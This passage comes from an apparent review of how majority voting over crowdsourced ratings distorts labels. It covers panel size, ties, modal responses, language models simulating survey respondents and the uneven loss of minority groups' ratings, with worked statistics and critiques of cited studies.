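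Raters can disagree without anyone being careless. Homan and colleagues suggest that raters disagreed about the "muffin" images because a muffin is a sweet cake in the United States and a flat bread roll in Britain. Five raters who happened to come from the same country might have agreed completely.

### Agreement as panels grow

Adding a rater can break a panel's unanimity but cannot restore it, so full agreement becomes less common as panels grow, even if people's opinions are no more divided.

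Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Problem of Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing with Binary Classes* that three raters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, which can give researchers false confidence in the result. In their study of 3,000 crowdsourced labels for online hate, full agreement fell from 28.4% with three raters to 19.5% with nine.

Agreement fell as the number of raters rose, as one would expect, but Salminen and colleagues' results are weak evidence about how quickly it falls. Suppose each panel of three was a random selection from the nine people who rated the same comment. On the 19.5% of comments where all nine agreed, every panel of three would agree too. On the others, the most even split possible is five against four, and even then 14 of the 84 possible panels, or one in six, would be unanimous. Panels of three should therefore agree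 on at least 19.5% + 80.5%/6 = 32.9% of comments, which is more than the reported 28.4%. The smaller and larger panels probably differed in some other way, such as who the raters were or which comments they saw. Salminen and colleagues also report that ten raters agreed more than any other number. This can't be true of full agreement on a fixed set of comments, though it could be true of one of their other measures of agreement.

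A more recent study isolates the effect of panel size better, although its raters are not people. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined 11 open language models with different prompts and scoring rules to create 880 raters. Each one read 189 interviews and decided whether the participant screened positive for depression. Lin then considered the 540 raters that were reasonably good at ranking participants who had screened positive on a standard questionnaire above those who had not. Two of these raters drawn at random disagreed on 40% of participants, and ten drawn at random were not unanimous on 94%.

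Lin calculated these percentages exactly from the full set of 540 decisions on each participant, so the participants and the rater pool were the same for every panel size. Any two raters still disagree about 40% of participants on average, so the increase from 40% to 94% comes from adding raters to each panel, not from more disagreement between them. If every participant had the same share of positive ratings and pairs disagreed 40% of the time, 96% of panels of ten would include dissent, which is close to what Lin found.

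The percentages themselves are weak evidence about human opinion. Many of the 540 raters are variants of the same model, and most of their disagreement came from some of them flagging far more participants than others. Among the 75 raters that met stricter accuracy standards, two random raters disagreed about only 12% of participants. Lin also added this analysis after seeing the main results and labels it exploratory.

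The share of items with any disagreement depends strongly on panel size, so it is a poor way to compare datasets. If 10% of people object to each comment (p = 0.1), 27% of comments will look disputed with three raters and 65% with ten. The proportion of rater pairs who disagree is a better measure because its expected value is 2p(1 − p), here 18%, for any panel of two or more.

### Ties

An even number of raters can split equally. At p = 0.3, 42% of panels of two tie, as do 26% of panels of four and 10% of panels of ten. Salminen and colleagues found ties in 4.11% of cases with ten raters.

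A researcher who averages the ratings can simply record 0.5. A researcher who needs a single label has to do something else, and three common solutions have different effects on the expected result. All the comments in this table have a positive share of 0.3:

| Raters per comment | Toss a coin | Ask one more person | Drop tied comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.114 |
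| 10 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.053 |

Breaking ties with a coin toss gives an even panel the same bias as a panel with one fewer rater. Breaking them by asking another randomly chosen person gives it the same bias as a panel with one more rater, because an extra vote can't change the result when an even panel isn't tied.

Many projects ask two people to rate each item and bring in a third when they disagree. If the third person is another random member of the population, the result has the same bias as a three-person majority vote, even though most items may have only two ratings. Dropping tied items is even worse for estimating the population mean, because it removes pairs whose average rating was 0.5 and keeps mostly pairs who both said no.

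## The limit case: a population reduced to its most common response

Ties and accidental majorities become rarer as panels grow. If everyone in the population rated a comment, the majority label would match the modal (most common) response. This label would have no sampling error, but it would give no weight to anyone with a different view.

### The jump at one half

For a yes-or-no question, as the panel grows, the probability of a positive majority label, g_K(p), approaches 0 if p is below one half and 1 if p is above it. The size of the error therefore approaches the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is also the fraction of people whose answers the label discards. This fraction is close to one half when opinion is closely divided.

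| Positive share p | Expected label, K = 3 | Expected label, K = 101 | Label, unlimited panel | Error, unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.000 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.420 | 0 | −0.49 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.580 | 1 | +0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 1.000 | 1 | +0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | +0.01 |

The label from an unlimited panel changes completely when opinion moves from 49% to 51%, but stays the same when opinion then moves from 51% to 99%, even though nearly half the population has changed its mind. The expected label from a three-person panel follows these changes much better, rising by 3 percentage points in the first case and 48 in the second.

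Someone who tracks opinion through majority labels could therefore miss a large change, or mistake a small one for a reversal. Across a dataset, the jumps partly smooth out because different items cross one half at different times. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, where the majority rate approaches 12.5%, adding two percentage points to every positive share would raise it only to about 14.1%. But if every item had a positive share of 49%, the same increase would take the majority rate from 0 to 100%.

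### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has C possible answers, barely more than 1/C of people may hold the most common one. Keeping only that answer then discards the opinions of nearly 1 − 1/C of them, which is nearly half for two options and nearly 80% for five.

*Total variation distance* measures this loss. For two sets of shares P and Q it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ × (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P_C − Q_C|)

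The total variation distance between two distributions of answers is the smallest fraction of people who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the distribution Q assigns everyone the most common response, which a fraction m of people actually give. The other 1 − m would have to change their answers, so the distance between Q and the actual distribution is 1 − m.

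As an example, take a comment that people rate from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 40% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

The most common response is 1, and its distance from the real distribution is 0.6. Guessing 20% for every rating, without knowing anything about the comment, gives a smaller distance of 0.2. On a yes-or-no question, the most common response is closer to the real distribution than a 50–50 guess only if more than 75% of people give the same answer.

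The mean of these ratings is 2.65. The median is 2.5 by the usual convention, because exactly half of people answer 1 or 2 and half answer 3 or more. Each summary is the best guess about a randomly chosen person's rating under a different penalty for being wrong:

| Summary | Value | Average distance from a person's rating | Average squared distance | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
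| Mean | 2.65 | 1.45 | 2.53 | 0% |
| Median | 2.5 | 1.45 | 2.55 | 0% |
| Modal response | 1 | 1.65 | 5.25 | 40% |

The mean suits questions about average perceived harm, but using it means treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5 and assuming that people use the numbers in the same way. In *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied safety ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. They warn that some raters may use only the ends of a scale, while others cluster around certain scores.

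The median depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. But it can also jump. If one person in a hundred moved from 2 to 3, the median would go from 2.5 to 3. The modal response is useful for guessing somebody's exact answer, and it is the only one of the three that makes sense for categories with no order, such as types of insult.

The modal response also depends on how finely the researcher divides the scale. Here it is "not at all harmful" because the 60% of people who see at least some harm split their answers over four options. If the researcher merged ratings 2 to 5 into one "harmful" category, the modal response would become "harmful" without anyone changing their opinion.

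Total variation distance ignores the order of the ratings. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give the example of a survey in which everyone answers "a great deal". Predictions of "a fair amount" and "not at all" have the same total variation distance from the truth, though the first is clearly closer. They instead use the *1-Wasserstein distance*, which for a numbered scale is the smallest average number of steps that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example, this distance is 1.65 steps for the modal response and 0.35 for equal shares, so the modal response does badly on this measure too.

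### How many raters it takes to find the most common answer

A researcher who does want the modal response may need a very large panel. For a yes-or-no question, the number of raters whose majority will be right 95% of the time is roughly

K ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

| Positive share p | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 15 |
| 0.40 | about 65 |
| 0.45 | about 270 |
| 0.49 | about 6,800 |

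Halving the distance between p and one half makes the required panel about four times as large. If the 270 ratings needed at p = 0.45 were instead spread over 270 randomly chosen comments, each rated by a different randomly chosen person, they would estimate average opinion across the dataset with a standard error of three percentage points or less.

Panels this large are rare, even among researchers who take disagreement seriously. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, collected an average of 23 ratings for each of 4,407 statements. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed, so the majority rating was "agree", and a language model had to agree to score on that statement. But if the population were evenly divided, 12 or more people in a panel of 21 would agree a third of the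 time, so these ratings are weak evidence of which side is the majority.

### Language models in place of survey respondents

Companies and researchers increasingly ask language models survey questions that they would otherwise put to people. If a model always gives the population's most common answer, its results have the same error as majority labels from an unlimited panel, and running it more times does not reduce that error.

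OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early model trained further on human feedback, came close to reducing some groups to their most common response. Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models and compared the probability each model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99.

To see whether that option was the modal response, they tested what they call modal representativeness. They sharpened each group's distribution of answers by *temperature scaling*, which raises every share to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. (In the five-point example, a fourth power would raise the modal response from 40% to 90%.) They then checked whether the model's answers were closer to the real distribution or the sharpened one. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the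 sharpened opinions of liberals and moderates, with about 99% approval of Joe Biden. If they had compared only the most common answers, the model would have scored as highly representative of Democrats. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023) similarly found a model good at predicting the answer that most members of an ideological group give.

Later work connects this narrowing to the training that turns a *base model*, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. In its basic form, their score is

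S = 100 × (1 − TV(human shares, model's shares) / TV(human shares, equal shares))

so a perfect prediction gets 100 and equal shares get 0. A purely modal prediction for the five-point example would get −200. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. Above a normalised entropy (a measure of disagreement from 0 to 1) of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question means a split of roughly 24–76, tuning made the predictions worse. They argue that learning from text forces a model to give some probability to every view people commonly express, whereas training for a reward encourages it to concentrate on whichever answer scores highest.

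This fits several other results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each survey scenario and found that instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than people's. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found that predictions of opinion improve steadily with training compute, but they chose base models for their main tests because post-training tends to reduce variety. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that one-sided training also makes it harder to steer a model towards other perspectives, and proposes training towards a chosen mix of perspectives instead. However, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a narrow range of answers may be appropriate when people strongly agree.

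### Asking for percentages

Newer models do much better than the modal response if the researcher asks them what percentage of people would choose each option. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the true shares, the *worth* of a model is

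r = V / G

where V is the average of θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂) + … over all questions, and G is the model's average squared error, summed over the options.

The same formula gives the number of respondents a purely modal answer is worth. On a yes-or-no question where a fraction q of people disagree with the majority, V is 2q(1 − q) and G is 2q², so r is (1 − q)/q. The modal answer is worth nine respondents when 90% of people agree, 1.5 when 60% do, and one when opinion is evenly split.

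Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 961 questions from older surveys. Guessing equal shares for every option was worth four respondents. Always giving the most common answer to these questions would, by algebra, be worth fewer than three. The models were worth between 6 and 23, so none was simply returning the most common answer. The models were worth between 7 and 49 on 250 questions they could not have memorised, because the polls were conducted after their training.

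These are still small polls. Asking 23 people an evenly split yes-or-no question gives a typical error of about ten percentage points. Adding models to a panel also helps less than adding people, because the models make many of the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen models together were only as accurate as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best single model, Claude Fable 5.2.

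*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how raters would divide over hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies: asking the model for a percentage, and asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. Asking for a percentage gave a closer match to the raters' split in 92.5% of comparisons, and in 98.3% when only items with strong disagreement were used. Repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. This is unsurprising, since a model that correctly identifies the more popular label will ideally give it all ten times, whether 51% or 99% of raters chose it.

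They also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, usually did worse than comparable chat models on the items with strong disagreement. This evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which are now old.

### Asking a model to play one person at a time

Many simulations instead give a model a person's profile, such as their age, education and politics, and ask how that person would answer. This can produce realistic averages while removing most disagreement between similar people. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 70% of one and 30% of the other would say yes. A model that gives every member their group's most common response will produce 100% and 0%. The overall average is still 50%, but the difference between the groups has grown from 40 points to 100.

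Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar pattern in language models' survey answers. They built profiles of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The profile explained 19% of the variance in people's own answers, but about 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers were closer than real people's to the average answer for a given profile. Running the same profile repeatedly added only 12% of the variation found among people with similar profiles.

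Here the models seem to approach each group's typical answer, not the most common answer in the whole population. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, also found that models greatly overestimate how well demographics predict attitudes, and that larger models did not fix the problem.

The overall spread of answers is usually too narrow as well, but it varies by model and question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models complete a questionnaire as Lithuanian employees. The ratings within one completed questionnaire had an average standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the real employees. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, simulated 340 Americans' answers to two questions about vaccines:

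| Predictor | Variance relative to real answers, vaccine safety | Variance relative to real answers, confidence in federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| Statistical model using the same profiles | 0.71 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave the middle answer on federal oversight for 86% of people, although 43% of the real respondents had chosen the most confident answer. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were instead more spread out than people's. Answers can also have a realistic variance but still miss opinions that people hold. Gemini 3 Flash's variance on vaccine safety was close to the human figure, but it chose "neither agree nor disagree" for 1% of people, when 26% had given that answer.

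In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to restore disagreement within groups by having a model generate several perspectives for each group before predicting its answers. Across four small open models, this brought the predicted distributions 8% to 26% closer to real ones than an earlier method did. But the predictions were best overall when every group counted equally. If the simulated opinions of each group were accurate, weighting the groups by their real share of the population would have given the best result.

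## Whose ratings are discarded

The bias from majority voting depends only on how many people hold each opinion. If 31% of a population would call a chatbot's reply harmful, a majority vote of the whole population labels it "not harmful" and discards 31% of the ratings. The estimate of average opinion is equally wrong whether those people are spread evenly through the population or mostly belong to one group. But when opinion differs sharply between groups, one group loses a far larger share of its ratings than another.

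### Two groups with different opinions

Suppose that 70% of the population belongs to a larger group, in which 10% would call the reply harmful. The other 30% belongs to a smaller group, in which 80% would. The positive share is

p = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31

so the modal response is "not harmful". Keeping only this label overrules 10% of the larger group's ratings and 80% of the smaller group's. The smaller group makes up less than a third of the population but gave 77% of the discarded ratings.

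With small panels the loss is less lopsided. On a panel of three, a rater who says "harmful" loses the vote if both of the others disagree, which has probability 0.69² = 0.476. A rater who says "not harmful" loses with probability 0.31² = 0.096. Members of the smaller group say "harmful" 80% of the time, so they lose 0.8 × 0.476 + 0.2 × 0.096, or 40%, of their ratings. The same calculation gives the other figures:

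| Raters per item | Larger group's ratings discarded | Smaller group's ratings discarded | Smaller group's share of all discarded ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 40% | 56% |
| 5 | 15% | 53% | 61% |
| unlimited | 10% | 80% | 77% |

The majority view in the smaller group can win the vote even when most of the larger group disagrees. If 80% of the smaller group find a reply harmful, the modal response becomes "harmful" once more than 37% of the larger group agree. With an unlimited panel, the difference between the fractions of ratings that the two groups lose equals the difference between their shares of positive ratings. Groups with the same mix of opinions therefore lose the same fraction of their ratings, whatever their sizes.

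### Raters who do not resemble the population

So far, the raters have been a random sample of the population. Suppose instead that the group in which 80% object makes up 64% of the population but only half of the rater pool. The positive share is 0.55 in the population and 0.45 in the pool, so the average of the pool's ratings is too low by 0.10, and the modal response changes from "harmful" to "not harmful".

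| Summary of the ratings | Representative raters (p = 0.55) | Actual pool (p = 0.45) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, any panel size | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Majority label, K = 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Majority label, K = 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Majority label, K = 101 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Majority label, unlimited panel | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With three raters, a small error in p, the share of the pool that would rate an item positively, shifts the expected majority label by 6p(1 − p) times that error. This multiplier is 1.5 when opinion is evenly divided and falls below 1 when p is under 0.21 or over 0.79. Voting therefore magnifies the effect of an unrepresentative pool on divisive items and reduces it on items where most people agree.

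Despite the reduction, the bias from voting remains. In the example with p = 0.31, suppose the smaller group makes up only 10% of the pool instead of 30%. The pool's positive share falls to 0.17, and three-person majorities lower the expected result further, to 0.08. With the individual ratings and each rater's group, a researcher can reweight the average to match the population, but the majority labels alone do not contain enough information for this.

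Changing the raters changes many labels in practice. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that 25% of a set of AI-generated images were safe according to most expert raters but unsafe according to a demographically diverse pool. In DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the experts instead chose "unsafe" more often than the crowd did. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model predicted how individual raters on a "jury" would vote, and changing the jury's composition altered 14% of toxicity verdicts. Neither percentage shows how much average opinion differed between the pools, because a small difference can change a label when opinion is almost evenly split.

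### How closely individual raters match the majority

An early attempt to measure whose views survive aggregation came from Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz in 2021. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, they analysed three datasets that had kept the individual ratings:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings | Yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 | 1 |
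| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 | 1 |
| Emotion | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 | 6 (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise) |

They used Cohen's kappa to compare each rater's answers on each task with the majority labels for the same items. Like Fleiss' kappa, it measures agreement beyond chance, but between only two sets of answers. They report that "a significant proportion" of raters scored between 0 and 0.4 on many of the tasks, but give no total for that range. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3, and for sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 had similarly low agreement. For joy, the majority labels matched most raters about equally well.

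A rater can have a low kappa even if majority voting kept most of their answers. Suppose that a rater and the majority each choose "disgust" for 2% of comments. They could give the same answer on 97% of all comments and still have a kappa of only 0.23, because two people who rarely choose "disgust" would agree on most comments by chance. The low kappa means that the rater and the majority seldom found the same comments disgusting, but it doesn't explain why. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that some raters with low kappas may have misunderstood the task or answered carelessly.

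They then used the sentiment dataset, which included the raters' demographics, to test whether agreement varied between social groups. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences between moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) were not significant, nor was the difference between men and women.

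The racial difference is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen Black rater would have a lower score than a randomly chosen White rater about 55% of the time. The test's degrees of freedom also imply 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 raters. If the analysis counted some raters more than once, the p-value overstates the evidence for a difference.

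*When the Majority is Wrong* cites this study as showing that aggregated labels fit White raters better because Black raters are scarce in typical pools. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The two-group example shows that a smaller group can lose a larger share of its ratings even in a perfectly representative pool. Munir and colleagues go further, claiming that majority voting typically defaults to "a Western, White, male perspective". The sentiment data weakly support the racial part of this claim and do not support the part about gender.

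### Minority ratings of sexism

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) examined whether discarded ratings are worth keeping. They used two sexism datasets, one of tweets with five raters each and one of Gab and Reddit posts with three. For 100 posts from each dataset on which raters had disagreed, an expert judged whether the minority rating was "valid", meaning that someone could explain and justify it, or "noise", meaning an arbitrary choice or a mistake. The expert judged the minority rating valid for 69% of the tweets and 76% of the other posts. GPT-3.5, an old language model, agreed with the expert 87% of the time.

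These percentages probably overstate how often the raters held different opinions. A rating can be justifiable even if the rater chose it carelessly, and only one person judged whether the ratings were justifiable. In the Gab and Reddit data, raters also had to choose one type of sexism for each post, and most of the valid disagreements arose because several types fitted. Two people who choose "aggressive attack" and "slur" for the same post may agree about how sexist it is.

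Pandya and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing a label: the majority's answer, an expert's answer (available only for Gab and Reddit), and the answer that the fewest raters had chosen. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set of labels. The table gives the percentage of test posts labelled sexist:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Majority rule | Minority rule | Expert rule |
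|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | raters | 31.5% | 34.3% | – |
| | BERT | 31.5% | 43.4% | – |
| | RoBERTa | 28.3% | 48.6% | – |
| Gab and Reddit | raters or expert | 24.4% | 27.9% | 24.3% |
| | BERT | 22.6% | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| | RoBERTa | 19.5% | 25.0% | 19.2% |

On the tweets, a difference of 2.9 percentage points between the majority and minority labels grew to 11.9 points in BERT's predictions and 20.3 in RoBERTa's. (The paper prints 9.9 for BERT, but its class percentages give 11.9.) The minority labels were also harder for the models to learn. BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 83 for the majority labels and 69 for the minority labels.

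The choice of rule had a larger effect on the labels for types of sexism. Five of the less obvious types, including backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating individual women, made up 26% of the minority labels, 12% of the expert labels and 11% of the majority labels. RoBERTa classified 0.15% of posts as "condescending" after training on majority labels and 2.45% after training on minority labels.

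The minority rule helps show what voting removes, but it does not estimate average opinion. With three raters and p = 0.31, the minority rule gives a positive label 47% of the time and the majority rule 23% of the time, while the true figure is 31%.

For the tweets, the published figures suggest that the bias from majority voting was small. All five raters agreed on 66% of tweets. On the other 34%, the majority and minority rules give opposite labels. The shares of tweets that the two rules label "sexist" differ by only 2.9 points, so the outvoted raters said "sexist" on roughly 18% of tweets and "not sexist" on roughly 16%. The effects of discarding these ratings mostly cancelled. If the outvoted side was about the same size in both cases, the average rating was only about one percentage point above the majority rate.

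### The boundary between offensive and hateful

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines which kind of question raters disagree on most. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three raters as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Raters disagreed on about half of the posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

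Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as showing that disagreement is concentrated at the point where offence becomes hatred. However, at least one rater chose "normal" for the other 57.4% of disputed posts, so most disputes were at least partly about whether the post was abusive at all. The significance test they cite is for a different result, that disagreement was most common when the majority label was "offensive" (68%), followed by "hate speech" (51%) and "normal" (36%). Some of this pattern is expected on any ordered scale, because raters can dispute the middle category from both sides.

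They then trained BERT in three ways. One version learned from the majority labels and another from the soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and its prediction was the average of those outputs. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label:

| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, hate/offensive splits | Confidence when wrong on these splits |
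|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Separate output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 49.5% |

None of the methods closed the gap between unanimous and disputed posts, and the per-rater method widened it. That method's accuracy was only 24.5% on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training cannot recover what majority voting discards and that the problem has to be fixed earlier, for example by replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm.

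But accuracy against the majority label is a poor test of whether a model has recovered minority opinions. A model that always predicted the outvoted rater's answer would score zero on these posts. Even a perfect model of public opinion would do badly on this measure. If a fraction h of people who choose between the two labels would say "hate speech", the probability that a 2–1 panel has a "hate speech" majority is

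3h²(1 − h) / [3h²(1 − h) + 3h(1 − h)²] = h

If h is 0.6, a model that predicts h exactly can match the majority label of a split panel only 60% of the time, about what the first two models achieved. A fairer test would compare the model's predicted proportions with those of a large panel, but HateXplain has no large panels.

The falling confidence in the last column is an improvement, since a model should have low confidence on posts that people disagree about. The per-rater method's poor result may also depend on the dataset and on averaging the outputs, which combines the raters' views again. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which introduced the method, found that it matched or beat the usual approach on seven subjective tasks.

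### Different values or different thresholds?

Raters can disagree in this way without having different values, although the title of Muhumuza and colleagues' paper refers to "minority values". In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' model, raters may differ in their thresholds or in the weights they give to a comment's features. Those who differ only in their thresholds would still rank all comments in the same order, unlike those with different weights.

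This affects whose ratings the vote discards, but not the bias in the population mean, which depends only on the share of people who rate each item positively. If people differ only in their thresholds, an unlimited panel produces the same labels as a person with the median threshold, and the vote overrules the strictest and the most lenient people. If people also differ in their weights, the labels may not match any one person's opinions. *Dealing with Disagreements* similarly warns that majority labels may not be internally consistent.

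HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about why they disagreed. On posts where raters split between hate and offensive, 58% of the pairs who chose different labels had an overlap of more than one half (the number of words both highlighted, divided by the number either highlighted). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes it unlikely that most of them had misread the posts, and is consistent with raters having different thresholds. But they may also have had different values, or have read carefully and been unsure which label to choose. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate genuine differences from noise with three raters per post and no information about the raters' backgrounds.

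The comparison is easier when the same people rate everything. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 Italian comments about immigration was racist. The most lenient rater judged 379 comments racist and the strictest 1,575, so thresholds clearly varied. If the raters had differed only in their thresholds, all ten would have judged the same 379 comments (12.6%) racist, and all ten would have judged the 1,425 comments (47.5%) that the strictest rater cleared not racist. In fact, all ten judged only 5.2% racist and only 23.8% not racist.

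Inconsistent answers could explain some of that difference. Cucco and colleagues also found two clusters of raters with different scales of racism, using a statistical model that allows each rater a personal threshold. The correlation between the scales was 0.60, so the clusters broadly agreed but ranked many comments differently. Ten raters are too few to estimate reliably how common each view is in the population.

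Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, link such differences to social groups. They studied about 50,000 comments that 10,000 people had rated on ten aspects of hate speech, such as disrespect and violence. Their model gives the odds that a rater chooses a rating k instead of the next lower one:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

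Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the aspect is (calls for genocide are more extreme than disrespect), α is the rater's reluctance to give high ratings, and τ is the difficulty of that step on the scale. After accounting for these, they found that people gave higher ratings to comments that targeted their own racial group. A fixed personal threshold cannot explain this, because it would apply equally to comments about every group.

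### Minority opinions and social minorities

A *minority of opinion* is the people who disagree with the most common answer about one item. A *social minority* is a group that is small or has less power in society. Majority voting always overrules the minority of opinion, whose members may or may not belong to a social minority. Pandya and colleagues' title refers to "minority voices", but they state in a footnote that they make no claims about minority raters or their protected attributes.

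The people whose ratings are discarded can even come mainly from the larger group. Suppose that 55% of a population belongs to a group in which 60% find a joke offensive, and that 10% of everyone else finds it offensive. Then 37.5% of the whole population finds the joke offensive, so majority voting labels it "not offensive" and discards the ratings of most of the larger group.

Majority voting discards more of a social minority's ratings when most of its members disagree with most other raters. This disagreement is most plausible for comments about the group itself, as in Sachdeva and colleagues' results. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, similarly finds that group identity influences ratings on socially charged tasks but doesn't consistently explain them on others, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

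*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looked for overruled groups in part of DICES, where 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. An algorithm learned simple rules for what each demographic group considers unsafe from that group's majority labels. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White raters, Generation Z and people with degrees. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall labels already reflected their views more closely.

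This is evidence that ratings are discarded unevenly, but it has two limitations. The rules could only mark conversations as unsafe, so they could not identify groups whose more lenient ratings the majority overruled. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's reply. Not every difference involved a disadvantaged group. In one case, Millennials objected when a chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting a user who believed the Earth was flat, while older raters were more likely to find this acceptable.

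Other studies find that demographics only weakly predict how an individual will rate. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language with a model that allows for each rater's general strictness. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of traits did. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. They also warn that differences between groups are harder to detect because many items are rated only by people from majority groups, as one would expect with small panels.

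Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model on 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, with a separate output for each person. Adding people's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and random groups worked about as well. *When the Majority is Wrong* used ratings from the same source and found that adding a full set of demographic traits reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.79 points on a five-point scale. The results are compatible because the 0.88 error came from a model that used only the text, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues' model had already learned from each person's other ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found that people's own ratings improved predictions much more than their demographics did.

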